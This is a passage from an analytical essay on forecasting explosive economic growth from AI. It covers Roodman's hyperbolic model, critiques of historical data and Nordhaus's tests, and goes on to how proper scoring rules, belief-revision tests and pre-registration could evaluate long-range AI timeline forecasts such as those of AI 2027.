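B corresponds to b, s sets the overall pace, and δ is a constant drift, which was estimated to be slightly negative. Shocks affect later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows the growth that follows, so a single shock can delay development for centuries. Kremer's regression added a separate error to each period and ignored these lasting effects. Roodman instead derived the full probability distribution for each observation given the one before, and chose the parameters that made the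 whole record most likely.

The preferred version uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one observation per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

| Series | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
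| GWP since 1 million BCE, ten-yearly data after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | About 0.5 | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | By 6600 BCE |
| French output per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | By 6600 BCE |

The last two rows are absurd. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, and the fitted equation can match that rise only with feedback so strong that most simulated histories explode in the Stone Age. Roodman considers total output more suitable because economies invest output, not output per person, in further growth. His argument is reasonable, but it means researchers have to use theory to choose which series to trust, since the same method gives nonsense for the others.

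We can check the 2047 date against economic growth up to 2019, when the forecast began. Ignoring the shocks and the small drift, the time left until the singularity is 1/(B·g₀), where g₀ is the growth rate at the start of the forecast. With B = 0.55, a singularity in 2047 implies that the world economy was already growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had actually doubled since 2000, growing by about 3.7% a year. Using that rate in the same formula moves the singularity to about 2068.

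Roodman's own test was a rolling-origin test with an expanding window. For each date, Roodman simulated 10,000 possible futures and recorded where actual output fell among them. If the model is correct, the results should scatter randomly between high and low. The fits became stable only from about 1500. After that, actual output was high in the simulated range during the first century of the industrial revolution, and low for every observation since 1960.

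No single result was very surprising. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum post discussed below, Roodman reports that the model fitted to data up to 1700 gave roughly a 10% chance of output in 1820 being as high as it was. It is more worrying that several high results in a row were followed by several low ones, which suggests that growth changed for reasons the model treats as independent shocks. The low results since 1960 matter most for forecasting the next few decades.

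The test also used modern reconstructions of past output. Nobody in 1700 had a figure for GWP in 1500, let alone in 10,000 BCE, so a forecaster then could not have fitted the model to these data, and the test is only pseudo-out-of-sample.

The same history of accelerating growth could be followed by explosion, collapse or slowdown. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. A singularity in a model is a sign that something left out has become important, and natural resources are one candidate he names. One simulation added a stock of resources that production depletes to a model economy that would otherwise have exploded. Output still rose steeply, but then crashed to zero. Korotayev, who studies similar curves in the history of life and technology, interprets the date of the singularity as an inflection point after which progress slows.

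Roodman concludes that steady growth is less secure than it seems. If people can invest output in every input, including technology and population, the usual equations of growth theory almost never produce a constant growth rate. Economists get constant growth by assuming that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Yet US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, and nobody has a simple theory that explains this. A future acceleration is therefore possible, but we can't tell from this when one would come.

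### One curve or several jumps

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson offered a different reading of the record, modeling output as the sum of several exponential modes that roughly correspond to foraging, farming and industry. Each mode grows at a constant rate, and a new mode starts too small to notice and eventually dwarfs the old one.

Two sectors that each grow exponentially can together imitate a hyperbola for a time. Suppose a farming sector of 1,000 units doubles every 1,000 years, and an industrial sector of 1 unit doubles every 20 years. Total growth starts at 0.07% a year. After 200 years the sectors are about equal and growth is 1.7%. After 400 years industry makes up nearly all of the economy and growth is 3.5%. During the transition, growth rises with the size of the economy, as in the explosive equation. Afterwards it stays at 3.5%, however large the economy becomes.

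Growth since 1960 has been slower than Roodman's equation predicts, whereas in Hanson's account roughly steady growth is normal until another mode takes over. But Hanson is no more conservative about the future. Extrapolating from the earlier transitions, he expected the next mode to have a doubling time of days or weeks, and thought very large changes were likely within a century. Roodman adds that if each new mode is faster and arrives sooner, the sequence also ends in a singularity.

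That extrapolation uses only two or three transitions, so its statistical support is very weak. It does suggest that smooth-curve and series-of-jumps models differ less on whether growth could explode than on what we would see beforehand. On a smooth hyperbola, decades of rising growth should provide a warning, whereas a new growth mode might be invisible in world output until shortly before it dominates.

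In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that economic growth had a long-run acceleration to extrapolate. The growth rate clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel found very little evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A single transition explains the record at least as well. The better archaeological datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth, and with newer estimates of one key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict it. Garfinkel also thinks the model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

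Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, although any value above zero produces a singularity. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Roodman also objected to judging fit by eye. Any curve fits any data if the differences can be attributed to an error term, so for a fair comparison the analyst has to state in advance how the errors should behave. That objection seems right, but it also counts against Roodman's model, whose errors come in runs. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be over.

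Another commenter on Garfinkel's post defended continuous acceleration as the simpler model. The commenter argued that three separate exponentials have more parameters than one noisy hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong, yet they fit the relatively good data since 1500 badly. But the commenter agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* later took a similar position, calling accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

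### Reconstructed data

Kremer's figures show how little it takes to remove the premodern acceleration. They put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. If the middle figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the growth rates before and after it become:

| Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
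| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the highest figure is correct, growth slowed. An error of this size is entirely possible, since one database that Roodman used to weight the observations gives an uncertainty of ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Roodman tested how sensitive the results are to such errors by raising or lowering all the output figures according to their uncertainty. The median explosion date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the case in the table above, where one figure is wrong relative to those on either side.

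The sources of the estimates are also less varied than they look. Kremer took most figures before 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to Garfinkel, those for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an even older book. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, explains that Angus Maddison, whose work supplies most historical estimates of output, also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Published population totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is partly because their compilers copied or adjusted earlier ones. The economist Brad DeLong also writes on the Equitable Growth website that the rough agreement between the estimates doesn't mean they are correct.

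A small error can greatly change population estimates for the oldest dates. Roodman checked a 1984 paper's estimate of 500,000 people for the period from 1 million to 500,000 years ago, and found that multiplying the paper's own inputs gave nearly 10 million.

Output is harder to reconstruct than population because it also requires estimates of income per person. DeLong (1998) produced a series reaching back a million years by combining Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes, which at the time covered only 1820 to 1992. For earlier dates, DeLong assumed that income rose with population growth as it did in the modern data, by $1,165 per person for each extra percentage point of growth. A model fitted to this series will show output and growth rising together, partly because DeLong used population growth to calculate output.

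Maddison later published independent income estimates for some of the dates, which amounts to a forward test of DeLong's method. The method did poorly. It estimated that income rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000 and then barely changed until 1500. Maddison's estimates fall slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, and then rise to $566 by 1500.

Roodman's series avoids DeLong's method but relies on other assumptions. Roodman sets income at $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and assumes that between Maddison's dates before 1500, income rose and fell with population. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the same land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400. The assumption about population obscures the Malthusian adjustment central to Kremer's theory.

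Kremer recognized that the population figures could reflect "an implicit model in the minds of those who constructed the data". But McEvedy and Jones, who constructed some of those figures, seem to have imagined population jumping after major inventions and then levelling off, which would make continuous acceleration harder to find. Kremer also notes that random errors in the figures make the estimated effect of population too small, which biases the test against the theory.

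These arguments support the broadest conclusion, that population growth sped up. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC and by about 2% in the 1960s, and no plausible error in the data could reverse that. But the data can't settle whether population followed a smooth hyperbola between those dates or its growth rate rose in a few sudden jumps.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

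Modern statistics are much better, so another approach is to work out what they should look like if a singularity were coming. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) does this for growth driven by computers and AI. The answer depends on how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace labour.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily businesses can replace labor with capital, such as computers. If it is below 1, cheap computing eventually stops mattering because production is limited by the workers it still needs. If it is above 1, businesses shift towards capital as it improves, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because capital can produce more capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

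Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
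| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Yes, but over a century from the threshold |
| Fast productivity growth outside the technology sector, which would suggest that official figures miss gains from computing | No |

The threshold is growth of 20% a year, which the simulation reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. If that trend continued, the share would reach 80% in 2100, plus or minus 20 years.

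These tests have an advantage over the long-run fits, because they check the mechanism and not just the shape of a curve. But the date of 2100 extrapolates the pace of a period when AI did very little. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises in proportion to

(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so each doubling of effective capital per worker raises the ratio by only 15%. Going from a 40% share to an 80% share means raising the ratio sixfold, which takes about 13 doublings. The trend since 2000 corresponds to a doubling roughly every seven years, hence the wait of about 90 years. If AI made effective capital double every year, the wait would be 13 years. If the elasticity were 1.05, the same journey would take 54 doublings, and the data can't distinguish 1.05 from 1.25.

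The negative results are therefore good evidence that no singularity was under way in the mid-2010s, but only weak evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus hoped the tests would be used to track over time whether a singularity was approaching. Repeating them each year would take little work, and the share of information capital would probably change first, given how much companies now spend on AI data centers.

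### GATE and the parameters history can't supply

Kremer's loop breaks if people no longer have more children when their income rises. AI could restore it, because companies can use income to buy more computers, which could do the work of additional researchers. Recent AI growth models represent this loop directly instead of fitting a curve to historical data.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, models AI's effect on economic growth in three modules. The first converts investment in chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can perform and the number of "digital workers" available to perform them. The third calculates the resulting output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Like Davidson's takeoff model, GATE can therefore produce accelerating growth,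 but it also includes costs of expanding too quickly and limits such as energy.

Calibrating a model like this means setting each parameter separately. Epoch AI supplies preset values with justifications and plausible ranges, but users can change how hard full automation is, how well AI and human work substitute for each other, and how fast research runs into diminishing returns. Data exist for some parameters, including the cost of computing and the past returns to research, but not for the compute needed for full automation, for the same reason as in Bio Anchors.

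Hindcasting the whole *GATE* model would be difficult because it leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which was nearly all productivity growth until very recently. A run starting in 1950 would lack a main cause of the growth that followed, so its failure to match the record would not be evidence about how the model treats AI.

Comparing the model's investment forecasts with actual spending is more promising, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret. The model assumes a planner who chooses investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. If the planner invests far more than real companies do, the model may have exaggerated the returns to AI, or companies may be too cautious, too short of credit or unable to capture the benefits. Two optional additions, one for uncertainty about AI and one for benefits that investors ignore, can each bring the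 planner's spending closer to actual spending. They make the model more realistic but also give users more ways to fit it to the data after the fact.

GATE's documentation presents it as a tool for exploring scenarios, which fairly describes what such a model can do without a track record. To test it against future data, a user would have to publish its settings and the investment, automation and output they imply for the next few years.

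## Scoring forecasts that resolve decades away

Publishing a model's predictions lets others check them, but they still need a way to score them. Choosing one is fairly easy for next year's benchmark results but harder for the date of full automation, because forecasters spread their probability over decades and may retire before the answer is known.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of someone who reports P when the outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if

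S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if only the honest report, P = Q, reaches the maximum. In their version higher scores are better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent papers reverse the sign so that lower is better. The examples below do the same.

Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper because they reward exaggeration. Suppose forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened, and one of them thinks an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70.

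The logarithmic score encourages forecasters to report the probabilities they believe. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.61 for reporting 70% and 1.39 for reporting 99%. The difference between two models' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, so summing these differences across forecasts adds up the evidence for one model over the other.

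For dates, the log score has an odd feature. If two forecasters each gave 4% to 2031 and the milestone arrives that year, they get the same score, even if one put the other 96% on neighbouring years and the other put it on the 2060s. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes distance into account:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability of arrival by date y, x is the actual arrival date, and the indicator 1{y ≥ x} is 0 before arrival and 1 from then on. The bracket is the gap between the forecast and the truth at each date.

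Suppose a milestone arrives in 2032. One forecaster had given even odds to 2030 and 2040, and another had been certain of 2035, with all dates meaning the start of the year. The certain forecaster scores 3 years, the size of the miss. For the other, F is 0.5 from 2030 to 2040, so the gap is 0.5 for the two years before arrival and the eight years after it. That forecaster scores 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 years, which is slightly better.

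The CRPS needs an end date if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never arrive. If the forecaster puts 10% on "never", the gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome stays at 0.1 or more after the milestone arrives, so the integral grows without limit. Stopping the integral at a stated year, such as 2100, keeps the score finite and the rule proper.

### What a year without arrival is worth

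Part of each forecast's score can be calculated before the forecast resolves. Suppose one model assigned a 10% probability to the milestone arriving by now, another assigned 1%, and it has not arrived. The log penalties so far are 0.105 and 0.010, and the Bayes factor in favour of the slower model is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should now give the slower one a probability of 52%.

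The evidence stays weak for a long time. Even a rival that gave arrival no chance at all can gain only a factor of 1/(1 − F) from non-arrival, where F is the probability that the faster model gave to arrival by then:

| Probability the faster model gave to arrival by now | Largest possible Bayes factor against it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

At the end of 2025, Lifland forecast a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by 2085. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence against that forecast will be at most 10 to 1.

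A forecast should also change as time passes without the predicted event. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. If mid-2027 passes without one and there is no other news, the probability of arrival by mid-2032 falls to 0.40/0.90, or 44%, and the median moves later. A correct forecaster would report a small delay like this in most possible futures, so a later date doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, though people sometimes treat it as proof.

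### Testing the revisions instead of the outcome

Another test can begin before the outcome is known, because rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their own revisions. A forecaster who says 50% today but expects to say 60% next month should say 60% now. So today's probability must equal the average of next month's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test with two quantities. If π is the probability of an event, the movement in one revision is (π_new − π_old)², and the uncertainty at any time is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50%. A little algebra gives

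movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2π_old − 1)(π_old − π_new)

If a forecaster's revisions are unpredictable, they average zero given what the forecaster already knows, so the expected movement in the forecast equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are probably overreacting, and people who become certain with hardly any movement are probably underreacting.

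Take a forecaster who goes from 0.50 to 0.30 and then to 0.55:

- Movement is 0.20² + 0.25² = 0.1025.
- Uncertainty falls from 0.2500 to 0.2475, a reduction of 0.0025.

Movement is 41 times the reduction, but for a rational forecaster the two are equal only on average over all the paths that might have occurred, and they often differ on a single path. Suppose someone is watching two coin tosses and forecasting the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an initial uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and total movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and movement is only 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

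Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, would be suspicious in a single series of forecasts. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, a rational forecaster's total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, though their simulations suggest the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who kept swinging between 30% and 55% would need over 30 swings to reach 2.07, or about eight years of quarterly updates.

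Pooling questions gives a stronger test. One rule of thumb is to require a total movement of at least 3, which a rational forecaster would produce on average across 12 questions that start at 50% and resolve. The questions should be independent, but a dozen questions about AI milestones are not, because one impressive model can shift all the forecasts at once.

With enough data, the test can detect excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Overreaction is a particular risk for anyone who updates an AI forecast every few months, because most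 of the evidence that arrives in that time is weak.

### The revisions of the *AI 2027* forecasters

One could apply this test to *AI 2027*'s forecasters, whose dates moved later and then earlier again. According to FutureSearch, by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, mostly because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents had impressed them. FutureSearch's own forecaster, whose initial date was later than either of theirs, moved from 2032 to 2031.

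These numbers can't go into the formula, because they are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be rational if nothing limits how far the value might move. To judge the movement, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. For an expected date, the total squared movement should on average equal the initial variance. If the standard deviation was 20 years, the variance is 400, and a shift of a year and a half contributes 1.5² = 2.25, less than 1% of the total. If it was 3 years, the same shift contributes a quarter. Lifland's range at the end of 2025, from mid-2027 to 2085, was closer to the 20-year case. The published dates are also medians, so the rule for expected values doesn't apply to them exactly.

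A better approach is to follow the probability of arrival by one fixed date, though the choice of date matters. Kokotajlo's January median implies a 50% chance of arrival by late 2029, and a revision that starts at exactly 50% contributes nothing to the test because 2π_old − 1 is zero. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 would be more useful, if the forecasters had recorded it at every update.

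Even then there would be very few revisions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and read the same evidence, so their two paths are not much more informative than one. They also changed the milestone from a superhuman coder in 2025 to the similar but somewhat less demanding Automated Coder, and a change like that can move the forecast date even if their views stay the same.

The published record therefore doesn't show whether the forecasters overreacted. In April, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, it subtitled the post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A rational forecaster should revise in both directions over time, but an overreacting forecaster's revisions would look much the same.

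### Forecasts with conditions

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again, which are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters consider this more informative than guessing how much governments or companies will slow it down. Their documentation had previously implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group's older medians may therefore be based on different assumptions about slowdowns.

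A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. This forecast's condition, "as fast as is technically feasible," has already failed if read strictly, because in November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would be unreasonable to discard a forecast that covers decades over a six-week delay, but the condition doesn't specify how long a delay would be too long.

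The condition is also most likely to fail when AI is advancing quickly, because companies and governments then have the most reason to slow down. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and full automation is feasible by 2028 in 40 of them. Companies deliberately slow down in 30 of those 40, because their models alarm them, but in only 5 of the other 60. Automation then arrives by 2028 in 10 of the 65 futures without a slowdown, or about 15%.

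Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance "if nobody slows down", and is exactly right about what is technically feasible. If everyone went at full speed in every possible future, the event would happen in 40% of them. But we can score the forecast only in the futures where everyone chooses to go at full speed. If the event happens in just 15% of those, the forecaster will look much too bullish despite being right about feasibility.

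Forecasters can reduce this problem by also publishing the probability that the condition will hold. If it holds, the log penalty is

−ln P(condition) − ln P(outcome given condition)

If the condition fails, the penalty is −ln(1 − P(condition)). Someone who expected no slowdown is then penalized for being wrong, instead of having the whole forecast cancelled. This works only if the outcome forecast, the 15% in the example, is for futures where the condition holds.

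The full-speed forecast is still worth publishing, because it is the one that matters for deciding whether to slow down. It can't be scored directly after a slowdown, but someone can rerun the model with the delays that occurred, as in the replays of Bio Anchors, and compare the result with what happened. A forecaster could make this easier by publishing dates in advance for several lengths of delay.

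### Which forecast counts

The AI Futures Project published a new model on December 31, 2025, and updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. With that many versions, one may well be close to the truth, and supporters could cite that one while critics cite the least accurate.

Scoring only the latest version is not much better, because forecasts usually improve as the event gets closer. It is fairer to score every version and weight each score by how long that version was current. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 20% for three months, 40% for the next five and 60% for the last four, and then it happens. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16. Their time-weighted average is 0.36, more than twice the final version's error.

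Scorers also have to compare the same statistic from the same forecaster. When the new model came out, several newspapers compared its median with *AI 2027*'s most likely single year (the mode) instead of with the old medians, which made the delay look larger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's reply, also describes how newspapers attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default at the time. The forecasters accepted that they hadn't displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

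A model's output may also differ from its author's opinion. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and personally gave 60% and 80% for the same dates. The likelihood ratio will favor the model by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, if the milestone arrives by January 2030, and will favor Halstead by about 2 if it hasn't arrived by January 2035.

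The adjusted and unadjusted forecasts should both be scored, because the adjusted one tests the forecaster's judgment and the unadjusted one tests the model's equations. If people credit the model when its author's adjustments were right, they will trust it too much when someone else runs it. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland pushed this back to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland later thought 2030 looked more accurate, but this is still an opinion because the milestone hasn't arrived.

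### How well long-range forecasts have done

If long-range forecasters in other fields had a good record, we might trust AI forecasts more before they resolve. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it isn't clear whether a chess computer would count. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 4% too high. But even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities or a simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell whether a correct one showed skill. As far as Muehlhauser could determine, nobody connected with the most prominent studies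 had ever checked the results.

The best evidence since then comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 they could score all the answers. The table gives the average squared errors (Brier scores) for the three time spans. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

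| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' error | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. At 25 years their error was about 0.05, while a forecast of no change would have had an error of 0.12. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference, and errors grew with the time span about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

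This shows that some 25-year forecasts can be good. But there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give them a chance of doing well. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts scored 0.97 for separating the countries that changed from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It explains this result as some mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

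AI milestones seem harder to forecast and score than nuclear proliferation. The nuclear specialists could start from a list of countries with weapons programmes, and they had seen other countries build the bomb, but nobody has seen AI research become fully automated. A takeoff model's final output also gives us only one outcome to score instead of dozens.

The study suggests checking in the meantime whether a forecaster's short-term and long-term probabilities are consistent. A constant annual risk f gives a cumulative probability of 1 − (1 − f)^T over T years, so someone who gives an event 10% in five years should give it 41% in 25, unless they expect the risk to change. Most forecasters in the study raised their probabilities too little for the longer period. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. Someone forecasting AI progress may have good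 reasons to expect the risk to change, but should be able to state them.

The choice of score also mattered. The nuclear specialists had thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and none occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their log penalty would have averaged 3.21, compared with 2.63 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who gave a very low probability to something that then happens. The log score seems right for forecasts of a very fast takeoff for the same reason.

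### Registering a model

Most of these problems are much easier to prevent than to fix. Before the results come in, a forecaster could register the following with an independent party. The entries are invented examples.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder, judged by a named panel with access to the leading companies |
| Version | Code, settings and input data, archived on 1 January 2027 |
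| Dates | Probability of arrival by the end of each year to 2100, and of no arrival by then |
| Condition | Deliberate delays at the leading company total under three months by the end of 2028 (60% likely) |
| Early results | Ranges for training compute, ECI, time horizon and revenue at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
| Adjustments | The model's output and the author's own forecast, listed separately |
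| Baselines | A trend extrapolation and one rival model, both run on the same day |
| Scoring | Log score and CRPS, every January, with each version scored while it is current |

The wording of the milestone should pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "AI does most of the coding" fails because "most" could refer to lines of code, hours of work or the value of the result.

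Forecasters should give small probabilities as numbers instead of rounding them to zero, because under the log score a single forecast of zero for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. In Tetlock's study, the scale had steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking whether the event will ever happen, and then by what date it becomes 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely.

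A baseline's score shows whether the questions were hard, but it is best to subtract that score from the forecaster's instead of dividing by it. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the usual ratios, called skill scores, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The distortion fades with many independent forecasts, but people forecasting AI progress don't have that many.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion. A modeler could enter their model's predictions in the same survey and have them scored within a year.

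Rival modelers could also agree in advance on how much a result should change their minds, as Tetlock and colleagues propose for academic disputes. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance that the ECI will pass 185 by the end of 2027 and another gives 10%. If it does, both sides multiply their odds in favor of the first model by 5 (0.5/0.1). If it doesn't, they multiply their odds in favor of the second by 1.8 (0.9/0.5). Anyone who doesn't update has to explain why in public.

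Finally, someone has to keep the register for longer than most AI companies have existed. A university library or a statistical society is probably a safer place for it than the forecaster's own website. The yearly scoring date also helps, because somebody has to open the file every January and will notice if a dataset has disappeared.
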